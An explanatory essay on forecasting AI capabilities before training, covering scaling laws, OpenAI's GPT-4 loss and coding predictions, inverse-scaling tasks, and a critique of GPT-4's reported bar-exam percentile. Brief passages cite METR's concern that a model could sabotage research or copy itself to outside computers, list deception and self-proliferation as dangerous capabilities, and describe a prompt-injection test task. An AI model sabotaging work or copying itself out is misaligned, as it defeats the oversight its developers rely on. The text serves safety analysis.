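# Can AI capabilities be forecast before training? The evidence, and the case of GPT-4's bar exam score

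## What a forecast made before training would have to predict

Capability forecasting means trying to predict, before an AI model is trained, what it will be able to do. A large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) acquires its abilities during a long training run rather than having engineers program them one at a time, and its developer learns which ones it has by testing it afterwards. With a forecast, the developer would know some of this while it could still change the plan. The best-documented case is GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives predictions for some of the model's results, based on much smaller models, but none for its most famous result, a simulated bar exam score that OpenAI placed in the top 10% of test takers.

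Before training begins, a developer has already chosen the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of text. From these it can work out the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations the run will take, counted in FLOP. A common approximation is six operations per parameter for every token, a token being a word or part of a word. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that compute for frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020.

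The developer also has results from earlier and smaller models. It can rarely do a trial run at full size, because it is usually feasible to train the largest models only once, as Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. Old frontier runs do become easier to repeat. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, and Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one Microsoft site could now complete around 70 such runs in the same time. But the newest runs have grown too, so developers still have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

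The developer wants to know whether the model will be good enough to sell, and whether it could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon or break into a computer network. These outcomes are harder to define precisely. An ability that could enable severe harm is called a dangerous capability. Training also happens in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Post-training then shapes the result, partly by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program or a person can score. A forecast of the first stage is little help in predicting the results of the second. The heise online news article *AI Safety Report 2026*, which covers the International AI Safety Report, describes improvements in capability as coming increasingly from post-training.

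### Loss and its scaling law

Developers are best at forecasting loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of that probability, so lower is better. It would be zero only if the text were perfectly predictable and the model predicted it perfectly.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other score, to compute, model size or data. For GPT-4, OpenAI used this one:

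L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and L(C) is the loss at the end of a run of that size. The exponent b is negative and sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. The constant a sets the scale, and c is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute is used. Researchers developed this form over several years.

In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, trained models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on larger and larger subsets of the same data. They found that error fell as a power of the amount of data in all four fields. The exponents were between −0.07 and −0.35, so error fell much more slowly than it would with the exponents of −0.5 or −1 that most theory had suggested. Better model designs reduced error but did not make it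 fall faster as data increased. The researchers expected that, with enough data, error in each field would level off at an irreducible minimum.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues then fitted power laws relating a language model's loss to its parameters, data and compute. Their compute exponent was about −0.05, which means that ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%. Their formula had no floor, though they noted that the curve would have to flatten before it reached zero. Later that year, in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues added a constant for the floor. It estimates the randomness of the data itself, since even an ideal reader cannot always tell which word a writer will choose next. The rest of the loss measures how far the model is from that ideal. They could estimate the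 floor for images but not for language, even with data from the largest models of the day.

Hoffmann and colleagues did put a number on it. They trained over 400 models and fitted a law with separate terms for parameters (N) and tokens (D):

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

If a developer splits its compute optimally between N and D, the part of the loss above 1.69 falls as compute to the power of about −0.15. Kaplan's exponent applies to the whole loss, so the two can't be compared directly, even though this one is three times as large.

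In an invented example, a developer sets C = 1 for the planned run and trains a smaller model with one ten-thousandth of that compute, which reaches a loss of 1.80. From this and other small runs, the developer estimates a floor of 1.00 and an exponent of −0.15. The smaller model's loss is therefore 0.80 above the floor. Raising compute 10,000 times multiplies that gap by 10,000^−0.15, or about 0.25, which leaves 0.20, so the forecast loss for the full run is 1.20. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gives the correct next token would rise from 17% to 30%, and the floor corresponds to 37%.

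Small errors in the fit change the forecast. With an exponent of −0.12 the forecast would be 1.26, and with a floor of 0.90 it would be 1.13. Leaving out the floor and using Kaplan's −0.05 gives 1.14, which seems a small error, but after another ten-thousandfold increase that version predicts 0.72, well below the example's floor. A real fit uses many runs to constrain the three constants together, but the floor is always extrapolated. For example, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (November 2026) uses a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte, while its best reference model had reached 0.638.

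Small runs can also mislead a forecast. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most new compute on larger models, with parameters growing as compute to the power 0.73. Hoffmann and colleagues found an exponent near 0.5, with data growing just as fast. They attributed the disagreement partly to the earlier group's use of one learning-rate schedule for every model, which understated how well shorter runs could do. To test their advice, Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's earlier Gopher, on over four times as much text, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every measure. But their results also curved slightly where a pure power law would give a straight line, so fits to the smallest runs and fits to the largest lead to different predictions. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that rebuilt part of their data, challenged their confidence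 intervals. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

### From loss to harm

People fear the harm a model might do, not a low loss in itself. A benchmark score, a result on a human exam and a dangerous capability lie between the two, and each step from loss towards actual harm adds assumptions that the fitted curve does not cover.

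A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. To predict a benchmark score from loss, a forecaster has to assume that better text prediction in general leads to better answers on these tasks, and at a rate that will hold at the new scale. The link between loss and score can be loose. Putting the sizes of Chinchilla and Gopher into the formula above gives losses of about 1.94 and 1.99, a gap of less than 3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states more generally that total loss is predictable before training, but that abrupt transitions break this kind of extrapolation for individual capabilities. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers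 in the training data, can also raise a score without any gain in ability.

When a model takes an exam written for people, its score is also compared with theirs. If the exam includes essays, the forecaster has to assume that graders will mark the model's answers as they would a person's. A percentile also depends on who else took the exam, so the same score can be impressive or ordinary. Readers then assume that the score reflects skills the exam doesn't test. A licensing exam tests only a few of the skills that a human candidate has spent years acquiring, and a model with the same score may lack the rest.

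Dangerous capabilities are even harder to forecast, because testers mostly cannot test them directly. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine, including weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation. Cyber-offense, another of the nine, includes finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions inside a network and evading detection. Testers therefore use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that any model able to do the dangerous task should also manage, so failure at the proxy counts as evidence of safety. They also depend on elicitation, the prompting, tools and extra training that bring out what a model can do, and a capable model looks weak when this is done poorly.

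*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out what a developer must assume to forecast the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. The developer tests current models for precursor abilities and plans to stop when they appear. That works only if the precursors must come before the dangerous abilities, and if the dangerous abilities take enough additional compute for someone to notice the precursors in time. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, judged that nobody could rigorously justify either assumption and that forecasters had no track record. Their standard is demanding, since they want grounds for halting development wherever the justification fails. A test that falls short of it can still change the estimated probability of a dangerous ability, and they accept that such tests give useful information.

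Harm depends on more than a model's capabilities. Someone must want to cause it, or the model must tend to cause it unprompted, a tendency that Shevlane and colleagues treat separately from capability. Safeguards must also fail, and so must defenders, who may have the same model. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observe in *Frontier AI Regulation* that whether an action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see while they build the model, since the same copywriting skill can serve a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong ends, so a forecast made under their rule would have to predict only capabilities.

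### Three different forecasts

People use "forecasting AI" for at least three activities, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about another.

The forecast here predicts what a model will score if a particular training run goes ahead with a given design, data and amount of compute. If the developer cancels the run, the forecast is neither right nor wrong.

Forecasting when some model, from any developer, will reach a given level is different from forecasting the result of a particular training run. The forecaster has to consider budgets, chip supply, new methods and competition, but does not need to know about any single run. In 2021, for instance, 73 competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score that anyone would have achieved by certain dates. Their average forecast for June 2023 was 63.4%, but Hoffmann and colleagues reported 67.6% for Chinchilla in March 2022. The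 miss reflects how fast the forecasters expected the field to move, and is not evidence that DeepMind could not have predicted Chinchilla's score.

The remaining kind of forecast predicts what a finished model will do once people use it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method. The company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and counts how often undesirable behaviour appears. It registered predictions for 20 kinds of behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking and made retrospective ones for other models in the GPT-5 series. Across all these predictions, the median error was a factor of 1.5, though the worst errors were around ten times larger. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

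For rarer failures, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad answer, even when a single try yields a safe one. The highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows. The researchers fit a line to the ten riskiest queries, on a transformed scale, and extend it. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

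These are good results, but both methods require a trained model, so a developer cannot use them to reconsider the training before it happens.

### What makes a forecast checkable

Every developer expects its next model to be better. An outsider can test whether the developer knew how much better only if the forecast gives a date, a number, its uncertainty and the information behind it. A registered prediction is one that someone writes down before the result is known, so that others can check it.

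A forecast's date does not always show what information went into it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run had started, but used none of the run's partial results, so for most purposes the prediction is as good as one made the day before the run. An early prediction that drew on an unreported trial run would be less valuable than it looked. A forecast of a task score must also specify the questions, the prompts, the tools, and how long the model may work on an answer.

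A forecast needs to state its uncertainty so that readers can tell whether it was bad or just unlucky. From the average MMLU forecast of 63.4% alone, we can't tell whether the forecasters would have found a score of 67.6% surprising. The direction of error also matters, because underestimating a danger makes people feel safer than they are. Jones and colleagues found that their method underestimated the worst query's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time.

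### Why the forecast has to come early

Several writers on AI safety argue that testing before release, which is enough for most products, is not enough for powerful models. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, gives three reasons. Thieves may steal the weights, the file of parameters that makes up the model. Employees may misuse a model that the public cannot access. And a model acting autonomously may pursue goals nobody intended, by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, while the company uses it internally or even during training.

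METR adds that a company can stop the risks from using a model by withdrawing it from the public or ending its internal use, but once the weights exist, ending the training run does not remove the risk that someone will steal them. The weights may be exposed for months before release. In its accounts of the industry, Epoch AI assumes that firms spend a model's research compute several months before releasing it.

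Shevlane and colleagues propose that developers test a model at regular intervals while it trains and pause if the results are worrying, which requires no forecast. But these tests come too late to inform decisions that must be made before training starts. METR, for example, wants companies to secure their weights before they develop more powerful models, and to avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle.

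The standard statement of this worry in policy debate comes from Anderljung and colleagues, a group of 24 from AI companies, universities and research institutes. Their paper describes an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem," in which a model may turn out to have dangerous abilities that nobody predicted or noticed, either during development or after release. They say that overall performance, measured by loss, has tended to improve smoothly with scale, but that specific abilities, such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved quite suddenly. They note that other researchers dispute this pattern. Barnett and Thiergart quote a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that until the company trains a model, predicting its capabilities is "like a fun guessing game for us."

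Anderljung and colleagues combine two failures with different remedies into one problem. A capability may be unpredicted, meaning that nothing about the smaller models indicated it, or undetected, meaning that the finished model had it but its testers missed it. Much of the paper's evidence concerns undetected capabilities. Users found that simply asking a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and customers can add abilities by training a model further or connecting it to a search engine. Even a perfect scaling law would not have helped predict these improvements unless the forecaster had also foreseen the techniques.

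The authors cannot say which models will be dangerous, so they conclude that regulators should assume the next generation could be. This conclusion is a precaution, and the case for it would be weaker if developers could show a record of forecasting the relevant capabilities correctly. The practices they propose for frontier models include risk assessments before training begins, which they described in 2023 as nascent.

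## OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4, made from smaller models

OpenAI used much smaller models to predict GPT-4's loss on a body of computer code and how often it would solve short programming problems. Both predictions were close. OpenAI wanted training methods that behaved predictably at every size, because a developer cannot tune a very large model by trial and error.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI describes spending about two years rebuilding its training system and testing it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4's predecessor, where it found and fixed some bugs. GPT-4 then became its first large model whose training performance it could predict accurately in advance. The predictions also served as a check on the training run, since a final loss well above the forecast would have suggested a problem.

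### Loss on unseen code

To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI trained small models by the same methods, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It measured their loss on an internal codebase, fitted the scaling law given earlier, and extended the curve to GPT-4's compute. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the curve.

The codebase was a sensible test because it was large and was not in the training data, so a model could not get a low loss by memorising it. OpenAI preferred loss to other measures because it tends to be less noisy across very different amounts of compute. But OpenAI published this loss curve only for code, not for ordinary prose.

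Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. OpenAI published a chart without the fitted constants or an error range, and scaled the compute axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. It withheld the model's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety. OpenAI made this forecast after the training run had begun, so it could not inform the decision to start the run. The forecast's accuracy did show that OpenAI's training methods scaled as expected over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute.

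### Pass rates on programming problems

Few people can tell what a given loss means in practice, so OpenAI also tried to predict results on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems. For each problem, the model writes a function from a description, and a program tests the code. The pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that pass.

OpenAI registered these predictions before training ended, using only information it had before training began. The smaller models used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI published the predictions together with the results, so outsiders have to trust its account of the timing.

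The predictions rest on a formula that OpenAI found to hold approximately:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = αC^(−k)

P is a set of problems, and E_P is the average over those problems. C is training compute, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models. The logarithm of a pass rate below 100% is negative, so the minus sign makes the left side positive. That side falls towards zero as the model improves, and k sets how fast.

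An ordinary average of pass rates would hide most of the progress that small models make. If a model's pass rate on a hard problem rises from 0.1% to 1%, the gain is less than one percentage point, but on a log scale it equals a rise from 10% to 100%. Using logs therefore lets a forecaster measure improvement long before the model is useful. It also makes the measure resemble loss, which is an average of negative log probabilities. Averaging over many problems helps too, because performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse as models grow.

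Unlike the formula for loss, this one has no floor. With enough compute, the left side approaches zero, which would mean the model solves every problem on every attempt. That may be a reasonable assumption for short programming problems with clear tests, but less so for a benchmark with ambiguous questions or mistakes in the answer key.

In an invented example, the full run uses 1 unit of compute. A model with 10⁻⁵ of that compute has an average negative log pass rate of 5.0, and one with 10⁻³ has 2.5. Multiplying compute by 100 halves the value, so 100^k = 2 and k is about 0.15. Going from 10⁻³ to 1 multiplies compute by another 1,000, which divides the value by 1,000^0.15, or about 2.8, and gives a forecast of 0.88. The forecast pass rate is e^(−0.88), or about 41%, compared with 0.7% and 8.2% for the two small models.

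The forecast is sensitive to the small models' results. If the better of the two passed 6.7% of the time instead of 8.2%, the forecast would fall from 41% to 34%. A real fit uses more than two models, so an error in any one of them has less effect.

These percentages are geometric means, which are lower than the ordinary average unless every problem has the same pass rate. Two problems with pass rates of 80% and 20% have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of 40%. So the formula does not directly predict the HumanEval score that people usually quote. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on that measure, compared with 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI published no advance prediction of GPT-4's score.

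### The problems that OpenAI left out

OpenAI excluded the benchmark's 15 hardest problems from its forecast and sorted the rest into six buckets of difficulty, according to how well smaller models did on them. This sorting did not depend on GPT-4's results, so OpenAI could not have used it to make the forecast look more accurate.

OpenAI published a chart for only one of the six buckets, the third easiest, where GPT-4's result was very close to the prediction. These problems suit the method well because OpenAI could accurately estimate the pass rates of several smaller models on them. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other five buckets were almost as good, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Without charts for those buckets, readers cannot judge the size of the errors.

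OpenAI does not explain why its forecast missed on the easiest problems. One possible reason is that the log measure magnifies small differences in pass rate when a model is nearly perfect. If the forecast is a 98% pass rate and the result is 95%, the negative log is 0.05 instead of 0.02, or two and a half times the predicted value, though a user would hardly notice the difference.

Problems that small models never solve are a more serious difficulty. If a model fails a problem in all 1,000 attempts, its measured pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so that one problem makes the average for the whole set infinite. The forecaster could substitute a small number, but the true pass rate might be one in 2,000 or one in a billion, and these lead to very different curves. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number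 of attempts. It hypothesised that the same relationship holds for every problem in HumanEval, but the fit provides no evidence about problems that the small models never solve.

The method can forecast how a weak ability will grow, but a new ability is, by definition, one that small models do not show. If every small model fails every time, a forecaster using the method cannot tell whether the ability will appear at full size.

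The difficulty is greater for dangerous capabilities. A program can check thousands of Python answers, so OpenAI could detect success rates far below 1%. Nobody can run thousands of laboratory trials to see whether a small model occasionally gives useful help with a biological weapon. Also, both of OpenAI's successful predictions were about code, so they don't show how well its methods would work for law, medicine or biology.

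### A downward trend that GPT-4 reversed

OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities were still hard to predict, and gave an example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The organisers received 99 submissions and gave prizes to 11 (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, *Inverse Scaling*, 2023).

In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. For instance, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5. He plays and wins $5. The bet loses about $47 on average, so he made the wrong decision even though he won. But the prompt begins with ten worked examples in which every good bet wins and every bad bet loses. A model could reach the correct answers in these examples with a simpler rule, which is to approve any bet that won.

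Small models scored close to chance. From around 10²² FLOP, models scored below chance, apparently because they could now pick up the simpler rule. Accuracy declined across three sizes of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend would have predicted a very low score for GPT-4.

Google researchers reported similar reversals a few months before GPT-4's release. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the prize-winning tasks on PaLM, a family of Google models. The largest had used nearly five times as much compute as any model in the original contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six of the eleven tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one.

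Wei and colleagues suggested that such tasks contain an easier "distractor" task. In their explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized ones do the distractor, and large ones ignore it and do the real task. The researchers call this explanation speculative and did not test it. Even if it is right, a forecaster can't use it to work out how large a model has to be before the trend reverses.

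GPT-4 did not reverse every trend of this kind. It did worse than every GPT-3 model on Memo Trap, in which the model has to complete a well-known saying with an unfamiliar ending, such as "Absence makes the heart grow heavy". On other tasks, performance first improves with scale and then gets worse. In Prompt Injection, the model has to copy out a sentence without obeying any instruction inside it. Models improved at this up to about 10²¹ FLOP and then deteriorated, as they became better at following instructions, including the ones they should have ignored. This pattern is more worrying for a safety forecaster than the one in Hindsight Neglect, because tests on small models would give false reassurance.

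McKenzie and colleagues doubted whether GPT-4 should count as part of the same series as OpenAI's earlier models. They also could not tell whether the version in the Hindsight Neglect test had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. If OpenAI had changed the design, data or post-training as well as the compute, scale alone might not explain the jump. PaLM's results reduce this doubt, since accuracy on Hindsight Neglect also fell and then recovered within that one family of models. Anyone forecasting a developer's next model has to allow for all of these changes anyway.

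The prompt can also change a trend. Wei and colleagues added one worked example to the prompts for the four tasks on which larger models had done steadily worse. As model size increased, performance on three of the tasks then fell and recovered, while performance on the fourth stayed roughly flat. Two forecasters who used the same models and questions but different prompts could therefore have seen opposite trends at the largest sizes.

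### No advance predictions for exams

OpenAI published no advance prediction for any professional exam, including the bar exam, on which it reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400. Neither the loss curve nor the HumanEval formula produces an exam score. A reader could easily assume that OpenAI had predicted the bar exam score, because the abstract of its technical report mentions both that score and the accurate prediction of "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance.

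Expecting GPT-4 to be generally better than GPT-3.5 would not have helped much either, because the results varied so much between exams. On AP Calculus BC, a US exam for school students with a top mark of 5, the score rose from 1 to 4. On AP English Literature it stayed at 2. On the AMC 10, a school mathematics contest, it fell from 36 to 30 out of 150. A forecaster would have needed a separate prediction for each exam, and some evidence from small models to base it on.

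### What became of the plan to register predictions

For later models, OpenAI planned to "register performance predictions across various capabilities before large model training begins", and it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. In the launch announcement, OpenAI argued that predicting capabilities was an important part of safety that received too little attention. If OpenAI has kept such a register, it is hard to find.

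Forecasting remained part of OpenAI's stated approach to safety. In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published nine months after GPT-4, the company said it would forecast how catastrophic risks were likely to develop, so that it had time to prepare safeguards. It gave this work to a team that would report regularly to an internal advisory group. Such forecasts could be useful to the company, but outsiders cannot check them if they stay in internal reports.

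OpenAI continued to use the GPT-4 results as its example of successful prediction. In August 2024, its employee Trevor Cai cited them at Hot Chips, a chip design conference, to argue that the industry should build much more computing capacity. The slides for the talk, *Predictable Scaling and Infrastructure* (Cai, 2024), contain no capability predictions for later models.

OpenAI's more recent safety documents describe how it tests models. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tests for dangerous capabilities during development and before release, and compares the results with set thresholds. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but reports that none reached OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. A preview of that card includes charts of how scores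 changed with reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem. These charts show measurements of models that OpenAI had already trained, although charts of this kind can look like scaling laws.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes at length its tests in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It compares Astra's results with those of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol and, for some tests, with thresholds based partly on expert opinion, but not with forecasts made before training. In Sandbox Bench, for example, models try to break into software of the kind OpenAI uses in its internal systems. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 targets and Sol on one. A prediction registered before training would have shown whether OpenAI expected a jump of that size.

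OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an earlier assessment that Astra might reach the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. After further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold, and it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards. Such a warning during development can be useful, but the forecast OpenAI proposed in 2023 would have come before the large training run.

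OpenAI has registered some predictions since GPT-4, but it needed the trained model to make the ones for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Even the test results for its newest models can be hard to find. In early December 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra among its recent updates, but no system card for GPT-6.2.

Other developers have published forecasts made from smaller models. Meta, for example, predicted a benchmark score for its largest Llama 3 model, but published the prediction alongside the result, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4. Companies have a reason not to publish earlier, since rivals could learn from a forecast what to expect of an unreleased model. A developer could avoid this by giving its forecast to an independent auditor before training and publishing it when the model comes out.

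## GPT-4's bar exam result and how it was measured

OpenAI credits the bar exam testing to outside collaborators at Casetext, a legal software company, and CodeX, a legal technology centre at Stanford University. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in detail. Two of its four authors, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo, worked for Casetext. The company had recently launched a legal assistant and confirmed that it ran on GPT-4, according to LawNext's *GPT Takes the Bar Exam Again* (2023). A good exam result was therefore useful to Casetext, but the researchers posted GPT-4's written answers online for others to judge.

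### How the researchers ran the exam

Most US states require new lawyers to pass a bar exam. Many use the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), a 12-hour test that the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE) writes. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions (the MBE). Six essays (the MEE) are worth another 120 points, and two practical tasks (the MPT) are worth the last 80. For each practical task, candidates receive a file of documents and a small library of legal sources, and write something like a memo for a senior lawyer. A strong score on one part can make up for a weak score on another. Passing scores range from 260 to 273, and 270 is enough in most of the states that use the exam.

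For the multiple-choice part, the researchers bought a practice exam that the NCBE had assembled from past questions to resemble a full-length MBE. The essays and practical tasks came from the July 2022 exam, the most recent one available to the public.

GPT-4 received each multiple-choice question separately, without worked examples, and a program marked its answers. It repeated the exam three times for each combination of prompt and settings, and the results were averaged. For the written parts, it received one sub-question at a time, lightly reworded as a complete sentence, because this produced more detailed answers. Human candidates receive the whole question at once and have to decide how much to write on each point, so the change probably helped GPT-4.

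Two of the authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the written answers out of 6. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers", which are real candidates' answers published by state bar authorities. They discussed each grade and say they tried to be somewhat conservative.

The researchers then converted these results into UBE points. GPT-4's 75.7% on the multiple-choice questions became 157 points out of 200. The points for the written parts match a simple proportion. For example, GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on the essays and received the same fraction of the 120 available points, which is 84. Real examiners instead scale written scores to have about the same average and spread as the multiple-choice scores, as Martínez (2024) explains in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*. A grade of 4.2 can be worth more or less depending on how well the other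 candidates wrote.

### The scores

| Part | Maximum | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MBE) | 200 | 116 | 157 |
| Essays (MEE) | 120 | 60 | 84 |
| Practical tasks (MPT) | 80 | 37 | 56 |
| Total | 400 | 213 | 297 |

OpenAI reported a score of 298, while the March 2023 draft by Katz and colleagues gave 297. A footnote in the draft explains that 297 uses GPT-4's average on the multiple-choice part, and that the best combination of prompt and settings would bring the total to 298 or more. Martínez divides OpenAI's 298 into 158 points for multiple choice and 140 for the written parts. OpenAI lists the score of 213 under GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT at the time.

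GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and about 68% for the average human candidate. It scored highest in contracts (88%) and lowest in civil procedure (61%), and did worse than the average candidate in constitutional law and torts. Its essay grades ranged from 3.5 in civil procedure to 5.0 in evidence, and its mistakes included dividing the assets of an invalid trust incorrectly.

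Katz and colleagues also gave the multiple-choice part to older OpenAI models. With four options per question, guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ada | 8.5% |
| Curie | 22.8% |
| Babbage | 23.9% |
| GPT-3 (text-davinci-001) | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT | 49.2% |
| GPT-4 | 75.7% |

The three weakest models did no better than guessing, so their scores don't indicate how fast stronger models would improve. The models in the series differed in training methods as well as size, so their scores don't form a scaling curve. The series did show progress, and in December 2022 two of the authors used an earlier version of it to forecast that a model would pass this part of the exam within 18 months. But ChatGPT had scored only about four points higher than GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 then scored more than 26 points higher than ChatGPT.

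### Where the "90th percentile" came from

A percentile is the share of test takers who scored lower. OpenAI put GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) and GPT-3.5 at about the 10th. It documented how it calculated most of its exam percentiles, but Martínez found nothing about the UBE in any source OpenAI cited. OpenAI could not have cited an official figure, because the National Conference of Bar Examiners doesn't publish UBE percentiles and most states publish only pass rates.

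Katz and colleagues wrote in a footnote to their draft that GPT-4's score would approach the 90th percentile on a chart from "a recent exam administration". The best-known charts of this kind come from Illinois, which published them for its own, similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019. The chart for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies this chart as the one the researchers used.

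Many people who take the exam in February do so because they failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. Repeaters do worse. In Illinois in February 2023, 35% of them passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. The median score is about 264 on the February 2019 chart and about 282 for July. GPT-4's score of 298 is only at about the 68th percentile on the most recent July chart, from 2018.

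Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeaters, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compared with first-time candidates alone. NCBE data put their average multiple-choice score at 143.8. He assumed the same average for the written half, which makes 287.6 overall. He then needed the standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely scores spread around the average. If scores follow a bell curve, a pass rate is enough to calculate it:

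σ = (x − μ)/z

Here x is the passing score, μ is the average, and z is the number of standard deviations between them, which follows from the share of candidates who failed. Martínez used New York's pass rate, and New York's passing score is 266. Suppose 27% of first-time candidates failed. On a bell curve, 27% of people are more than 0.61 standard deviations below the average, so σ is (266 − 287.6)/(−0.61), or about 35. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, or about the 62nd percentile, the same as Martínez's estimate.

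For a comparison with people who had passed, he removed every score below 270. His results, with the February figures for contrast, are:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates (Illinois) | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates (Illinois) | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

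The abstract of Martínez's published paper puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but the 45th is consistent with his method. About 31% of first-time candidates score below the passing score of 270, and 62% score below GPT-4's 298. So 31% of candidates pass with a lower score than GPT-4, which is 45% of the 69% who pass. The abstract of his 2023 working paper also gave the 48th. He later changed how he estimated the spread of scores, so the figure in the published abstract is probably left over from the working paper.

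These percentiles are unofficial too. They depend on scores following a bell curve, and the 15th percentile for the written parts is especially rough. To calculate it, Martínez assumed that everyone with a written score below 135 had failed the exam, and removed them. He acknowledges that this is implausible, because some of them will have passed by doing well on the multiple-choice questions. But the main objection to the 90th percentile doesn't depend on these assumptions, because it comes directly from the two Illinois charts.

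Katz and Bommarito told Reuters in May 2023 that they stood by the 90th percentile. They called it conservative, saying they had discarded some high essay scores and used comparison results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have harmed law students' learning. Neither reason addresses the number of repeaters in February. Both Illinois charts also predate the pandemic, so the pandemic is no reason to prefer the February one. They said their final paper would correct some misunderstandings. Its main text compares GPT-4 with passing scores and average candidates but gives no percentile for the whole exam.

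### Checking the score itself

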